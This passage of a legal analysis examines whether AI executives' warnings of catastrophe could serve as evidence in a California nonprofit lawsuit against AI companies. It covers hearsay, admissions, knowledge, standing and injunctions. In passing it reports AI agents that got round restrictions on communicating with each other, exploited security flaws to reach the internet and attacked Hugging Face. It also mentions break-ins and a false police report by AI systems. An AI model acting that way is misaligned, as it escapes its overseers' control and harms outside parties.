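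| "civilization destruction" (Musk, 2023) | Perhaps | Perhaps | Doubtful | Television broadcast |
| "permanently destroy humanity" (DeepMind researchers, 2025) | Yes | Employees, some of them senior | Probably | Published paper |
| "control over superintelligence" (Zuckerberg, 2026) | Yes | Yes, chief executive | Yes | Essay on company website |

The plaintiffs are in the best position against Anthropic. American securities law requires a company's chief executive, its senior finance officers and most of its directors to sign a registration statement, so Anthropic could hardly argue that nobody authorized its Form S-1. Amodei was speaking as the company's chief executive when he told the Senate about biological weapons. His 25 per cent figure is slightly more open to challenge, because the interviewer asked for *his* p(doom) and Anthropic could say that he gave a personal opinion. That argument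 would probably fail, since he was on that stage because he runs Anthropic, and the company constantly speaks about the danger of AI.

Zuckerberg's essay raises even less doubt, because he published it on Meta's website and described Meta's plans in it.

The complaint offers almost nothing against OpenAI that meets section 1222. Altman made his two early statements before the organization existed. He was its co-chair by the time of the *New Yorker* profile, but he was talking to startup founders about his hobbies, a setting closer to Sills's bar than to the conference room. It is also unclear which OpenAI entity he could have been speaking for. The nonprofit of 2016 is now the OpenAI Foundation. The other defendant, OpenAI Group PBC, took its present form only in 2025, and the plaintiffs would have to explain why a statement by the nonprofit's co-chair nine years earlier should count against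 it.

Musk's quotations have a similar problem. He was chief executive of SpaceX in 2014, but the plaintiffs have sued what Claims Journal calls SpaceX's AI division, not the rocket business, and neither that division nor xAI existed then. The 2023 interview is a closer call. Musk had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada that March, a month before the broadcast, and in the interview he announced that he planned to build an AI. The plaintiffs could argue that he was speaking as the head of the new company, but they would still need to connect it to the two defendants.

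Whether the Google DeepMind paper counts as Google's words depends on its authors' duties, because most of them are not executives. *Bowser* cites an earlier case in which a drug company's director of regulatory affairs said that nobody had determined a product to be safe, and the director's title alone did not make that statement the company's admission. The argument for attributing the DeepMind paper to Google is stronger, because Google employs many of its authors to study the paper's subject, and one of them, Shane Legg, is a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist. Google may reply that its researchers publish their own scientific conclusions and that others set its policy.

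Even a statement that passes every test is admissible only against the company that authorized it. Anthropic authorized Amodei to speak for Anthropic, so his 25 per cent estimate is still hearsay against Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. At trial the judge would have to sort the quotations by company, and the present list might contain none that are admissible against OpenAI or SpaceX.

### Words a company has adopted

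Section 1221 treats a party as having made a statement if the party knows what it says and shows by words or conduct that it believes it. In *Bowser*, a Ford technical specialist had written about faulty turbochargers, and the buyers had no evidence that he was authorized to do so. But the California Court of Appeal held that the information was admissible against Ford because a second engineer, who did have authority, had passed it on as correct.

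Some of the early warnings could still count as the company's words through adoption if an executive repeated them after taking office. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read Altman the sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence from his 2015 blog post. Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, neither disowned nor clearly endorsed it. Blumenthal had suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Later in the hearing, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. The plaintiffs would do better to use that answer, because Altman gave it in his own words, as chief executive, before a congressional committee.

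A clearer case of adoption came two weeks later, when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed it. Signing it shows that they accepted the statement, whether or not they wrote it. The published list gave their posts and companies, although each would say that he signed as an individual.

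Google similarly announced the DeepMind paper on DeepMind's official blog in April 2025, in a post by Legg and three colleagues. If the judge doubted that the researchers had authority to speak for Google, the plaintiffs could point to the company's own promotion of their work. It is debatable whether promoting a 145-page paper means adopting every sentence in it.

The plaintiffs need recent statements from Musk to use against SpaceX, and two would be easier to use than his older remark about "summoning the demon." He joined the call to pace AI development in September 2026, seven months after SpaceX acquired xAI. In February 2024, when he was already running xAI, he sued OpenAI and alleged in his complaint that AGI is a grave threat to humanity.

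### The federal rule

Federal courts have a broader version of the exception. Rule 801(d)(2)(C) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, worded much like section 1222, covers statements by people whom a party authorized to speak on a subject. Rule 801(d)(2)(D) goes further and covers any employee's statement about a matter within the scope of the job, if made during the employment. An engineer with no authority to speak for OpenAI could still make an admission about the system she maintains.

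The nonprofits would benefit from the federal employee rule only if a defendant moved the case to federal court, where judges apply the federal rules of evidence even to claims under state law. The move might matter less than the wording of the rules suggests, because the California Court of Appeal concluded in *Bowser* that California's exception, section 1222, is closer to the federal rule than it looks. The court relied on *Dart*, in which the justices treated whatever an agent says while acting within the scope of his authority as said by the company. It rejected Ford's argument that emails between its own employees could never count as the company's words.

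A federal judge, unlike a California judge, may consider the statement itself as part of the proof that the speaker had authority, though it cannot be the only proof. An email signature can therefore help show authority in federal court. The DeepMind paper and internal messages from ordinary researchers would also be easier to admit there. Altman's remarks from early 2015 would be no easier to admit, since he was not yet working for OpenAI in any capacity.

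The federal rule also doesn't cover Jacob Coxon's warning about what Anthropic's staff believe if he gave it after his resignation took effect. The plaintiffs could call Coxon as a witness instead, but the defendants could then object that his testimony about what colleagues said is hearsay.

### Hearsay inside hearsay

For seven of the ten warnings, counting the *New Yorker* profile, the plaintiffs cite someone else's account of the words, which adds a layer of hearsay. A news report that Amodei gave a figure of 25 per cent contains two out-of-court statements, Amodei's about AI and the journalist's about Amodei. Section 1222 covers Amodei's statement but not the journalist's, because the journalist does not work for Anthropic. Section 1201, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code* (2025), allows such evidence only if every layer has its own exception.

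Testimony that relays a chain of statements is inadmissible if any one of them lacks a hearsay exception. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2010) considered Talmadge Abram's testimony about who owned a cow. Abram said Thadio Aaron had told him that Jimmy Smith had told Aaron it belonged to Straw Hill Farm. The farm conceded that Smith's words would count as its own admission. The testimony was still inadmissible because Aaron's job at the farm did not cover the matter, so no exception applied to what he told Abram. Jones's testimony about Craft in *O'Mary* had three layers but was admissible because each had an exception.

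Altman's line about the end of the world is weaker evidence than the cow example. The plaintiffs take it from an article that Stanford published nine years after the event, and that article's author may well have taken it from an earlier one. Finding the original would solve the problem of relying on journalists, but not the deeper problem that Altman was not speaking for OpenAI.

The hearsay problem is usually easy to fix for the other quotations. The judge can hear Amodei's words in a recording of the Axios conference and Musk's in the broadcast of his interview, so the plaintiffs don't have to rely on a reporter's account. The DeepMind paper and Zuckerberg's essay are available in full, so there is no reason to prove their contents through *Fortune* or anyone else. The official record of the Senate hearing is also technically hearsay, because it is a stenographer's account of what Amodei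 said, but California has an exception for public records.

The *New Yorker* quotation is harder to prove. If Tad Friend kept no recording, the plaintiffs would need him to testify that he heard Altman say it. Friend might refuse, and California strongly protects journalists from having to hand over unpublished notes. The plaintiffs could instead ask Altman whether he said it.

The most thorough solution is a deposition, in which the plaintiffs' lawyers could ask Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg whether they said each quotation, what they meant and whether they still believe it. California's Code of Civil Procedure lets a party use the deposition of an opponent's officer for any purpose, so the answers would be admissible whatever the status of the original remark. This could even make the 2015 quotations useful again. If Altman testified as OpenAI's chief executive that he still thinks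 superhuman AI is the greatest threat to humanity, the date of his blog post would no longer matter, but he could also testify that he has changed his mind.

Depositions from other lawsuits are harder to use as evidence. Several current and former OpenAI leaders testified in Musk's case against the company, and the nonprofits would no doubt like to use the transcripts. In *Bowser*, the buyers played depositions that four Ford employees had given in an earlier class action. The California Court of Appeal allowed this, but only after considering whether Ford had had a similar reason to cross-examine those witnesses in the earlier case. Companies often do not question their own people at depositions, to avoid helping the other side. Ford had more reason than usual to question these witnesses, because two of the four had left the company and might not be available at trial.

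### Proving that the original is genuine

The plaintiffs also have to authenticate each recording and document, which means offering enough evidence that it is what they say it is. The standard is low. An attendee of the Axios conference could confirm that the video matches what happened, or the organizer could confirm that it made the recording. Anthropic's filing is on the securities regulator's website, and Meta is unlikely to deny that it published its chief executive's essay. Deepfakes may make judges more careful with clips of uncertain origin, which is one reason to get a recording from the organizer rather than social media.

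The Texas Lawbook, writing about federal practice, says an email is typically treated as authentic if the party objecting to it produced it in the lawsuit, but it can still be hearsay. Two of the Ford documents failed the hearsay test. They came from Ford's files and the court was willing to assume they were genuine, but nobody knew who had written them, so nobody could show that the writer had authority.

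### The rest of the statement

When one party puts part of a conversation or document in evidence, section 356 of the Evidence Code lets the opposing party introduce the rest of it on the same subject, and anything else needed to make the quoted part understandable. This helps the companies because the exceptions for admissions work only against the party that made the statement, so Anthropic cannot normally offer Amodei's public remarks in its own favour. If the plaintiffs quote his 25 per cent estimate, Anthropic can introduce what he said about the other 75 per cent.

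This would correct most of the omissions in the complaint. Meta could restore the words missing from Zuckerberg's sentence, SpaceX could restore Musk's qualification about probability, and Google could point to the chapters on prevention. The rule only allows additional material on the same subject, so Zuckerberg's views on data centres would not be admitted merely because they are in the same essay as his views on superintelligence.

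Section 356 can also help the plaintiffs. If Meta introduced the reassuring parts of the essay, the plaintiffs could respond by introducing the essay's discussion of recursive self-improvement.

A company may also ask the judge to exclude a quotation under section 352, which allows exclusion when the danger of undue prejudice substantially outweighs the value of the evidence. Mitsubishi tried this, and Sills called it a "classic error" to treat evidence as unfairly prejudicial merely because it damages a party's case. Undue prejudice comes from evidence that stirs up emotion and has little bearing on the issues. Amodei's testimony about biological weapons bears directly on them. Altman's half-joking line about the end of the world is a better candidate for exclusion, although the risk of prejudice is smaller when a judge decides the case without a jury.

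### Admissions that bind and admissions that don't

An authorized admission under section 1222 is an evidentiary admission. It is one piece of evidence, and the company may explain it, contradict it or call other witnesses who disagree. Amodei could testify that 25 per cent was a rough guess, that he included outcomes far short of extinction, or that he would give a lower figure today, and the judge could believe him.

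A company makes a judicial admission when it concedes a fact in its formal answer to the complaint, agrees to it with the other side, or admits it in reply to a written request under the Code of Civil Procedure. The opponent then needs no evidence of that fact, and the company cannot dispute it at trial unless the judge lets it withdraw the admission. Ford made such an admission in *Bowser* by stipulating that it was liable under California's consumer warranty law, but the buyers still needed the emails to prove fraud.

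None of the ten quotations, including the one from Anthropic's Form S-1, is a judicial admission in this lawsuit. Anthropic prepared that filing for investors and a regulator, not for the San Francisco court. Statements made in other lawsuits are not judicial admissions here either. Musk's 2024 complaint against OpenAI binds nobody in the nonprofits' case, though it can still be used as evidence of what he thought.

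An employee's failure to answer does not bind the company. In *Inzunza v. Naranjo* (2023), a wrongful death case against a truck driver and his employer, the trial court deemed the driver to have admitted certain facts and barred the employer from disputing them. The law firm WSHB reports that the Court of Appeal reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial because the driver's deemed admissions did not bind his employer. Adding Altman as a defendant would therefore not let the plaintiffs bind OpenAI through any deemed admissions of his.

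The plaintiffs can still use written requests to settle smaller disputes. They could ask Anthropic to admit that the video of Amodei is genuine, that he was chief executive at the time and that he had authority to discuss the risks of AI. Anthropic could not easily deny any of this honestly, and its answers would resolve the authentication and section 1222 issues. The plaintiffs would not get it to admit that AI has a 25 per cent chance of ending badly.

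### Words as evidence of knowledge

A statement is hearsay only if a party offers it to prove that it is true. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes are failing, and she later hits another car. The other driver can use the mechanic's statement to show that she had been warned, but he would need other evidence to prove that the brakes were failing.

The complaint makes both kinds of claim. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs allege that the companies "are not wrong" about the danger, and they need an exception to the hearsay rule to prove that from the companies' own words. They also allege that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. For that claim, the words matter as evidence that someone at the company held a belief or received a warning.

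In *Bowser*, five of the Ford documents were not authorized admissions, so the buyers could not use them to prove that the engine had the problems described. But the buyers could use them to show that the employees who received them knew about the problems. Where the author was a Ford employee, they could also use section 1250, a separate exception for statements about the speaker's own state of mind. The California Court of Appeal held that the employees' knowledge counted as Ford's, which supported the buyers' claim that Ford had concealed the defects. Other evidence, including sworn statements that Ford's staff had made when Ford sued the engine's manufacturer, proved that the defects were real.

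The nonprofits could divide their evidence in the same way. Incident reports and expert witnesses would have to show that AI systems escape control, and the executives' warnings would show that the companies foresaw this. VandeHei and Allen (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026) write that no industry has documented its own foreseeable risks so loudly. They expect lawyers to use Altman's and Amodei's public warnings as proof that the companies knew, and the companies to reply that they spoke about the dangers often and worked hard to reduce them. The companies could have both known about the dangers and responded in this way.

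Even the oldest quotations can help show what a company knew. Altman's February 2015 blog post is good evidence that he then believed superhuman AI threatened humanity, though it cannot prove against OpenAI that the threat is real. He presumably remembered that belief when he helped found OpenAI that December, and California's Civil Code treats a company as having notice of what its agents know and ought to pass on. OpenAI would object that the law doesn't cover a founder's personal opinion from before the company existed, and that a belief about hypothetical machines is little evidence about the models it sells in 2026. The second objection is stronger, and it also applies to Musk's demon remark, made four months before the blog post.

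In a jury trial, a company can ask the judge to instruct jurors to consider a document only as evidence of knowledge. Here the judge would decide without a jury, and could use Amodei's forecast as proof of what Anthropic believed but would have to avoid treating it as proof against Google or Meta that the forecast is right. Appeal courts generally presume that trial judges can keep these uses separate. They also review most rulings on evidence leniently, so a company that lost a dispute over a quotation at trial would find it hard to win an appeal on that ground alone.

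## What the warnings are meant to prove

Even after a judge admits a warning, the plaintiffs have to connect it to something the law requires them to prove. The warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger. They are weaker evidence that the danger is real, or close enough for a court to act on, and they cannot show that the nonprofits themselves have lost anything.

### Knowledge

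California's leading decision on knowledge in a public nuisance case concerns lead paint. Ten cities and counties sued paint manufacturers on behalf of the people of California, and a trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove the hazard from homes. In *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), the California Court of Appeal largely upheld that ruling but excluded homes built after 1950. The California Supreme Court then declined to hear the companies' appeal, according to Neltner's *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals* (2017).

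The appellate judges required actual knowledge, meaning evidence that a company must have known of the hazard, not just that it should have discovered it. The companies objected that in the early twentieth century nobody could measure lead in a child's blood or trace how household dust got there. The judges replied that a company only had to know that lead paint inside homes posed a serious risk to children, even if it did not understand the precise route.

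Some of the evidence came from the companies' own publications. In 1900 Sherwin-Williams's internal magazine, *The Chameleon*, called white lead "a deadly cumulative poison" and noted that it tended to crumble from painted surfaces. NL Industries acknowledged in its 1912 annual report that lead dust endangered its workers.

The judges also inferred knowledge from what the whole industry knew. In 1910 a congressional committee considered a bill to put a skull and crossbones on white lead, and a lawyer for most of the country's paint manufacturers opposed it. Four years later an official of the manufacturers' association told a convention of house painters that lead dust in a room was very dangerous. The judges thought it unreasonable to suppose that leading companies had missed this. In the 1930s a trade association also sent its members information about children poisoned by paint on toys,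 cradles and woodwork.

By this standard, AI companies would struggle to deny that they know of a risk. Amodei warned the Senate about biological weapons, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Inferring a company's knowledge from what its industry knows is most useful against Meta and SpaceX, because a company competing to build frontier AI must have heard what its rivals told Congress. Amodei's testimony would not be hearsay if it were used only to show that these companies knew of the risk.

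It is harder to say exactly what the AI companies know. The paint companies knew about a poison that had already killed children, in cases doctors had described in medical journals. Amodei believes that AI might go very badly, but that belief counts as knowledge of a danger only if the danger exists. So the claim that the AI companies know of a danger depends on what the plaintiffs' experts can prove about it.

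Those experts would face close scrutiny. In *ConAgra*, the California Court of Appeal examined the documents behind the plaintiffs' experts' conclusions rather than simply accepting them. The judges wrote that an opinion based on speculation has no value as evidence. They disregarded one expert's claim that all of a company's advertisements promoted lead paint, because the company also sold paint without lead.

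The paint companies were liable because they knew about the hazard and helped create it by promoting lead paint for use inside homes. Knowledge alone was not enough, and neither was selling the paint or failing to warn about it. The judges reviewed hundreds of advertisements and found that many did not show the companies promoting lead paint for interior use, for example because they were only about exterior paint.

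The nonprofits could argue that AI companies similarly promote agents for work with little human supervision while knowing that agents sometimes act outside their limits. But advertisements for interior lead paint implied that it was safe, whereas AI executives have repeatedly told the public that their technology is dangerous. The warnings that prove the companies knew of the risk also make it harder to accuse them of hiding it. The plaintiffs may not need to prove promotion for the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

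*ConAgra* is also an unusually favourable precedent for plaintiffs. Law360's *Lead Paint As A Public Nuisance In California* noted that the decision departed from appellate rulings in every other jurisdiction that had considered the issue. The California Supreme Court's refusal to hear the appeal does not mean it agreed with the decision, and the AI companies could ask it to rule differently.

### Harm weighed against usefulness

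An interference has to be unreasonable to be a public nuisance. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang, the California Supreme Court said judges decide this by weighing the gravity of the harm against the social usefulness of the activity. The executives' warnings help show that the harm is grave, since they are about human extinction. But a judge would also have to consider how likely extinction is, and the executives' estimates may not be reliable.

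The companies would emphasize how useful their products are. The plaintiffs can fairly reply that the order they want would leave those products on the market. The judge should therefore weigh only the extra benefits of more capable systems, such as medical discoveries that today's models cannot make.

The break-ins and false police report at the start of the complaint came from systems that already existed on 12 November. The order's cap on capability, as reported, would let the companies keep running those systems, so it would not stop a current model from doing the same thing again. To justify the cap, the plaintiffs have to show that more capable models would do greater harm, and for that they rely heavily on the forecasts.

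### Unfair practices

The plaintiffs can also rely on the "unfair" part of the UCL. California's appellate courts use three tests for unfairness in consumer cases, and the warnings' value as evidence depends on which test the judge chooses.

Some courts weigh the harm to the victim against the usefulness of the practice. The warnings would matter in that comparison for the same reasons as in the nuisance claim, and would face the same objections.

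Other courts require the practice to conflict with a policy in a specific constitutional provision, statute or regulation. They adapted this test from *Cel-Tech* (1999), a California Supreme Court decision about a dispute between competitors. An executive's fears add almost nothing under this test, because the judge looks at what lawmakers have decided. The nonprofits could point to SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which lists a model escaping its developer's control among possible sources of catastrophe. But the legislature responded by making large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so the companies would argue that the state chose disclosure over a ban.

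A third group of courts borrows a test from federal consumer law. The practice must cause a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The warnings help the plaintiffs argue that people cannot avoid the injury. Someone alarmed by Amodei's testimony can cancel a Claude subscription, but that would not protect them from an epidemic that a stranger started with an AI system's help. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the injury is more than speculative.

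### Harm that has not happened yet

Under section 17203 of the UCL, a court can issue an injunction before a company has broken the law, because the section covers anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition. For this purpose, a company's plans are better evidence than its warnings. Zuckerberg writes in his essay that Meta should devote computing power to AI systems that improve themselves, which is something Meta proposes to do. Amodei's 25 per cent figure is less useful here because it concerns an outcome that nobody proposes to bring about.

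The plaintiffs would still have to show that the planned practice is unlawful or unfair. If they argue that it is unlawful as a public nuisance, they need to show that it threatens real harm, and courts have been cautious about nuisances that have not yet happened.

In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), property owners near an airport sued over jet fuel stored next to their land because they feared an explosion. The California Court of Appeal held that they could not bring a private nuisance claim based solely on fear of a future injury. In *Korean Philadelphia Presbyterian Church v. California Presbytery* (2000), the same court said more generally that an injunction requires evidence of what the defendant is likely to do, and that the plaintiff's fears are not enough. The nonprofits can distinguish both cases because they have evidence of past incidents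 and of the companies' plans, but they have much less evidence that a catastrophe would follow.

An Illinois case is more encouraging for the nonprofits. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the state's supreme court upheld an order closing a toxic waste site above an abandoned coal mine, even though regulators had approved it. The court relied on expert evidence that the ground could sink and chemicals could escape, and required a "dangerous probability" of injury. Justice Howard Ryan wrote separately that a lower probability should be enough if the threatened harm is severe. That is close to the argument the nonprofits need, since few harms could be more severe than those Altman and Amodei describe. But it was one judge's opinion in another state, and the experts in that case could examine the site and the chemicals buried there.

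Lawyers were sceptical about suing over a future AI disaster even before the nonprofits filed. In September 2026, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* considered whether anyone could sue before disaster strikes if the executives are right about the risk. According to the headline, attorneys said "not so fast".

*The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a non-lawyer, reports similar pessimism from several better-informed people. It explains that American law tends to stop behaviour resembling something that has already killed people, rather than speculate about what might. The post suggests comparing AI development to shoddy work on a safety-critical system, such as building a bridge with poor materials, and citing deaths to which chatbots have allegedly contributed. It concludes that such a case could be won if the facts about AI risk were widely known and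 acknowledged. Executives' warnings might help with that, but a judge decides a case on its evidence, not on how many people share a belief.

Hetzscholdt distinguishes showing that AI poses serious risks from showing that the law lets a court suspend a whole category of technological development. He thinks the plaintiffs have made a much stronger case for the risks than for the court's power to do this.

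### An order before trial

A judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction weighs the plaintiffs' chance of winning and the harm each side could suffer before trial. The California Supreme Court explained in *Butt v. State of California* (1992) that a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other, but the plaintiffs must still have some possibility of winning.

The gravity of the warnings could help the plaintiffs most under this flexible test. A judge who doubted the plaintiffs' legal theory might still grant a temporary order if the alternative was a serious risk of mass death. But the harm has to be likely to occur before the trial ends, perhaps in a year or two. None of the complaint's ten quotations predicts a catastrophe in that period. Further break-ins by AI agents are much easier to predict, though a judge could respond to those by ordering better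 containment.

The companies would argue that a freeze could set their research back by months and let rivals outside the lawsuit overtake them. But Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model weakens that argument.

Government plaintiffs have an advantage when courts weigh harms. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a government sues to enforce a law that expressly allows injunctions and shows it will probably win, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can try to rebut this. California's attorney general could invoke the presumption against OpenAI, but the nonprofits would have to prove that the balance of harm favors them.

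Private plaintiffs have tried to get quick orders against AI companies before. *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, describes its writer's federal lawsuit in Hawaii. He sought a temporary restraining order, an even shorter-lived kind of injunction, to keep OpenAI from deploying its products in the state, arguing that the products could cause irreparable harm there. The nonprofits are asking for a broader order, but they can point to actual break-ins.

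### Failure to control the systems

The allegation that companies cannot control their systems connects the past incidents to the feared catastrophe, but forecasts are poor evidence for it. Altman could think that AI will end the world through criminal misuse, even if it always does what its users ask. Technical statements about how existing systems behave are more useful. The article in *The Chameleon* is a good comparison. It described white lead as poisonous and prone to crumbling off walls, and a reader could work out the danger from those two facts, although the article did not predict an epidemic of lead poisoning.

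The equivalent for an AI company might be one test report showing that a model ignores instructions to stop and another showing that it can find security flaws in other people's software, though neither would contain the word "catastrophe". Hetzscholdt describes similar behavior in the July attack, when OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on communicating with one another, then exploited security flaws to reach the internet. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organizations, investigated parts of the incident, so the judge would not have to rely only on OpenAI's account.

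A company's admission that it does not fully understand its models proves less. Hetzscholdt thinks the important question is whether the available controls are adequate for the probability and severity of the risks. A judge could examine part of that question by looking at how often the controls have failed and how quickly the company noticed. The answers might differ between companies, so evidence that OpenAI's containment failed in July does not prove that Google's would.

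### The plaintiffs' own loss

Warnings about danger to humanity do not show that any of the four nonprofits has been harmed. Anyone could bring a UCL case for the general public until 2004, when California voters passed Proposition 64. It limited private UCL lawsuits to plaintiffs who have suffered an injury and lost money or property as a result of the practice they challenge.

*California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (Evans, 2023) explained how a nonprofit can meet this requirement. The insurer Aetna had adopted a policy to discourage doctors from referring patients outside its network. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, estimated that it spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding. Its staff wrote a guide for members, dealt with Aetna on doctors' behalf and asked state regulators to act. The lower courts ruled that the association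 had no right to sue, but the California Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that staff time has economic value even if the employees are on fixed salaries, because the organization could have used that time for something else.

The loss can be very small, but it must come from resources the organization spent to protect a genuine mission it already had. Money spent preparing or pursuing the lawsuit does not count. Ball (2023), in *Batten down the hatches, a new wave of UCL claims*, predicted that many advocacy groups would rely on the decision and that lower courts would have to resolve "substantial ambiguity" about its limits.

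The nonprofits allege that they diverted resources, which could meet this test, but at trial they would need evidence of particular projects. For example, Heat Initiative could describe a child safety campaign that it postponed to deal with dangerous AI agents, but it would have to explain how the agents threatened its existing mission. The Alliance for Secure AI could more easily show a connection to the subject but may find it harder to say what other work it gave up. The case could continue even if only one of the four had standing.

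The warnings might explain why the nonprofits spent the money. An organization that heard Amodei's testimony could reasonably decide to study AI and biological weapons. But the law requires a loss caused by a company's business practice, and the companies could argue that the nonprofits were reacting to a speech. The court rejected a related argument from Aetna, that the doctors' association had caused its own expenses by choosing to oppose Aetna's policy. The nonprofits have a stronger case if they spent the money responding to an actual incident or a new model.

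The nonprofits might lack standing in federal court. Evans relied partly on older federal decisions about organizations that diverted resources. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court read the most important of those decisions narrowly and said that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing". That ruling does not change how California interprets its own statute, but if a company moved the case to federal court and the nonprofits lacked standing there, the federal judge would have to send the case back.

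### Special injury and a law to break

Under section 3493 of California's Civil Code, a private person who sues directly over a public nuisance must show a special injury. The injury must differ in kind, not just in severity, from what everyone else suffers. If a quarry causes a landslide that blocks a public road, a driver whose car is hit by the rocks has a special injury, but a driver who only has to take a longer route does not.

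The warnings make the special-injury requirement harder to meet, because a plaintiff's injury is less distinct when the catastrophe threatens everyone. In *Koll-Irvine*, the property owners' public nuisance claim failed partly because other people near the airport faced the same danger from the fuel.

The nonprofits sued under the UCL, so they will probably argue that Proposition 64's requirements apply instead of section 3493's. UCL plaintiffs can often rely on a law that they could not enforce directly. The companies would reply that section 3493 deliberately limits nuisance suits by private parties and that the nonprofits are trying to get around it. If the judge agreed, the nonprofits might also have to show that their diverted staff time is a special injury. Hugging Face, whose platform OpenAI's agents attacked, would have a much more obvious special injury.

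An executive's fear also cannot make a lawful practice unlawful. The plaintiffs rely on public nuisance to establish that AGI and recursive self-improvement are unlawful. *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017) helps them because, according to Justia's summary, a court can find a public nuisance even if no statute or regulation has declared the activity unlawful. If the companies argue that nuisance is not the kind of law the UCL can enforce, the plaintiffs can answer that California's Penal Code makes maintaining a public nuisance a misdemeanour. They would still have to prove that there is a nuisance.

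### Each company's part in the harm

The plaintiffs need a separate case against each company. In the lead-paint litigation, the People of the State of California's *Brief in Opposition* (2018) argued that each manufacturer was a "substantial factor" in creating the nuisance because it made, sold and misleadingly promoted lead paint for use inside homes. A company can be a substantial factor without being the only cause, or even the main one.

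The court still examined each company separately. It would not hold the paint company Fuller, whose liability ConAgra had inherited, responsible for advertisements that independent hardware stores placed, because nobody had shown that Fuller was involved. The trial judge cleared another defendant, ARCO, largely because the evidence did not connect its predecessors to the ten cities and counties.

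The AI plaintiffs can use logs and investigations to show whose system was responsible for past incidents, but there is no such evidence for a future catastrophe. Each company could say that a rival is more likely to cause one, or that rivals would build the same technology anyway. The plaintiffs could answer that each company adds to the danger by speeding up the race, and ask the judge to treat that as a substantial factor. This argument fits what several executives have said about competition better than it fits *ConAgra*, where lead paint was already on the walls.

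Amodei's forecast is about AI in general, and he did not say which company would cause the disaster. Even if he is right, the plaintiffs would need evidence about Google's or Meta's own systems to justify an order against either company.

### One warning from complaint to trial

In 2023, Amodei warned in testimony that AI might enable large-scale biological attacks within two or three years. His warning is a good example of how a warning's role could change during the case.

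On a demurrer, the judge would assume that Amodei gave this testimony and could infer that Anthropic knew of the risk. That would help the plaintiffs show knowledge, but the companies would probably focus on what the complaint still lacks. When Microsoft faced an earlier lawsuit over training AI on personal data, it complained of 198 pages of "doomsday hyperbole" and said the plaintiffs had identified no harm to them individually, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft says AI data privacy lawsuit 'devotes 198 pages to doomsday hyperbole'*. The nonprofits in this case have at least alleged that they diverted resources. Amodei's testimony does not settle the legal question of whether a threatened biological attack can be a public nuisance.

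If the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, the judge could ask whether the prediction came true, since the two or three years have passed. The plaintiffs would need an expert to explain what current models can do. They could also point out that Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic would reply that Amodei had warned about a future without appropriate safeguards, and that it had added them. The two sides would then argue about whether the safeguards work.

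By trial, the plaintiffs should have better evidence than a 2023 forecast. Through discovery, they could obtain Anthropic's tests of each model and records of attempts to get past its safeguards. The Senate testimony would still help to show that Anthropic knew of the risk by July 2023, and lawyers could use it to challenge Amodei if he played down the danger on the witness stand. It might also influence the choice of remedy. Amodei asked Congress to require testing of new models, so his testimony is more direct support for an order to test them than for an order to stop building them.

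## How much weight a forecast of catastrophe can bear

If a statement is admissible, the judge may consider it but does not have to believe it. How much the statement proves is called its weight. Amodei's warnings would probably be admissible against Anthropic, so the two sides would mostly argue about their weight.

A person's statement is usually strongest as evidence when it describes something that person did or saw. OpenAI was describing its own agents' actions when it acknowledged that they attacked Hugging Face in July, and engineers can check that account against computer logs. Amodei's forecast of catastrophe is a guess about something that has not happened. He knows more about AI than almost anyone, but nobody can yet check whether his forecast is right.

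### Speculative opinion

The California Supreme Court's *Sargon v. Univ. Southern Cal* (2012) is the state's leading decision on speculative expert predictions. Sargon Enterprises, a dental implant company with fewer than 20 employees, had contracted with the university for a five-year study of its new implant. The university did not deliver proper reports, and a jury awarded Sargon $433,000. Sargon also sought lost profits, and its expert, the accountant James Skorheim, was ready to testify that a successful study would have made it one of the world's market leaders. He put the lost profits at between $220 million and $1.18 billion, although Sargon's best annual profit had been about $101,000.

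After an eight-day hearing, the trial judge excluded Skorheim's testimony, and the California Supreme Court agreed. Skorheim had compared Sargon with six giant companies that it did not resemble in sales, staff or research spending. His reasoning was also circular, because he attributed the giants' success to innovation and then used that success to prove they were innovative. The justices repeated an older federal warning about figures that convey "a delusive impression of exactness". They added that judges should be vigilant about such testimony because the future is inherently hard to predict.

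The justices read sections 801 and 802 of the Evidence Code to mean that a judge should exclude an expert's opinion if it is speculative, if it relies on material that experts cannot reasonably use, or if the material does not support the reasoning. But the judge must not choose between competing experts at this stage or demand certainty.

*Sargon* alone would not keep out Amodei's figure, because he would not be testifying as the plaintiffs' expert and courts generally admit a party's own statements even when they are opinions. The decision would matter if one of the plaintiffs' experts adopted his number. That expert would have to explain why the risk is 25 per cent rather than 5 or 50, and could not simply cite Amodei.

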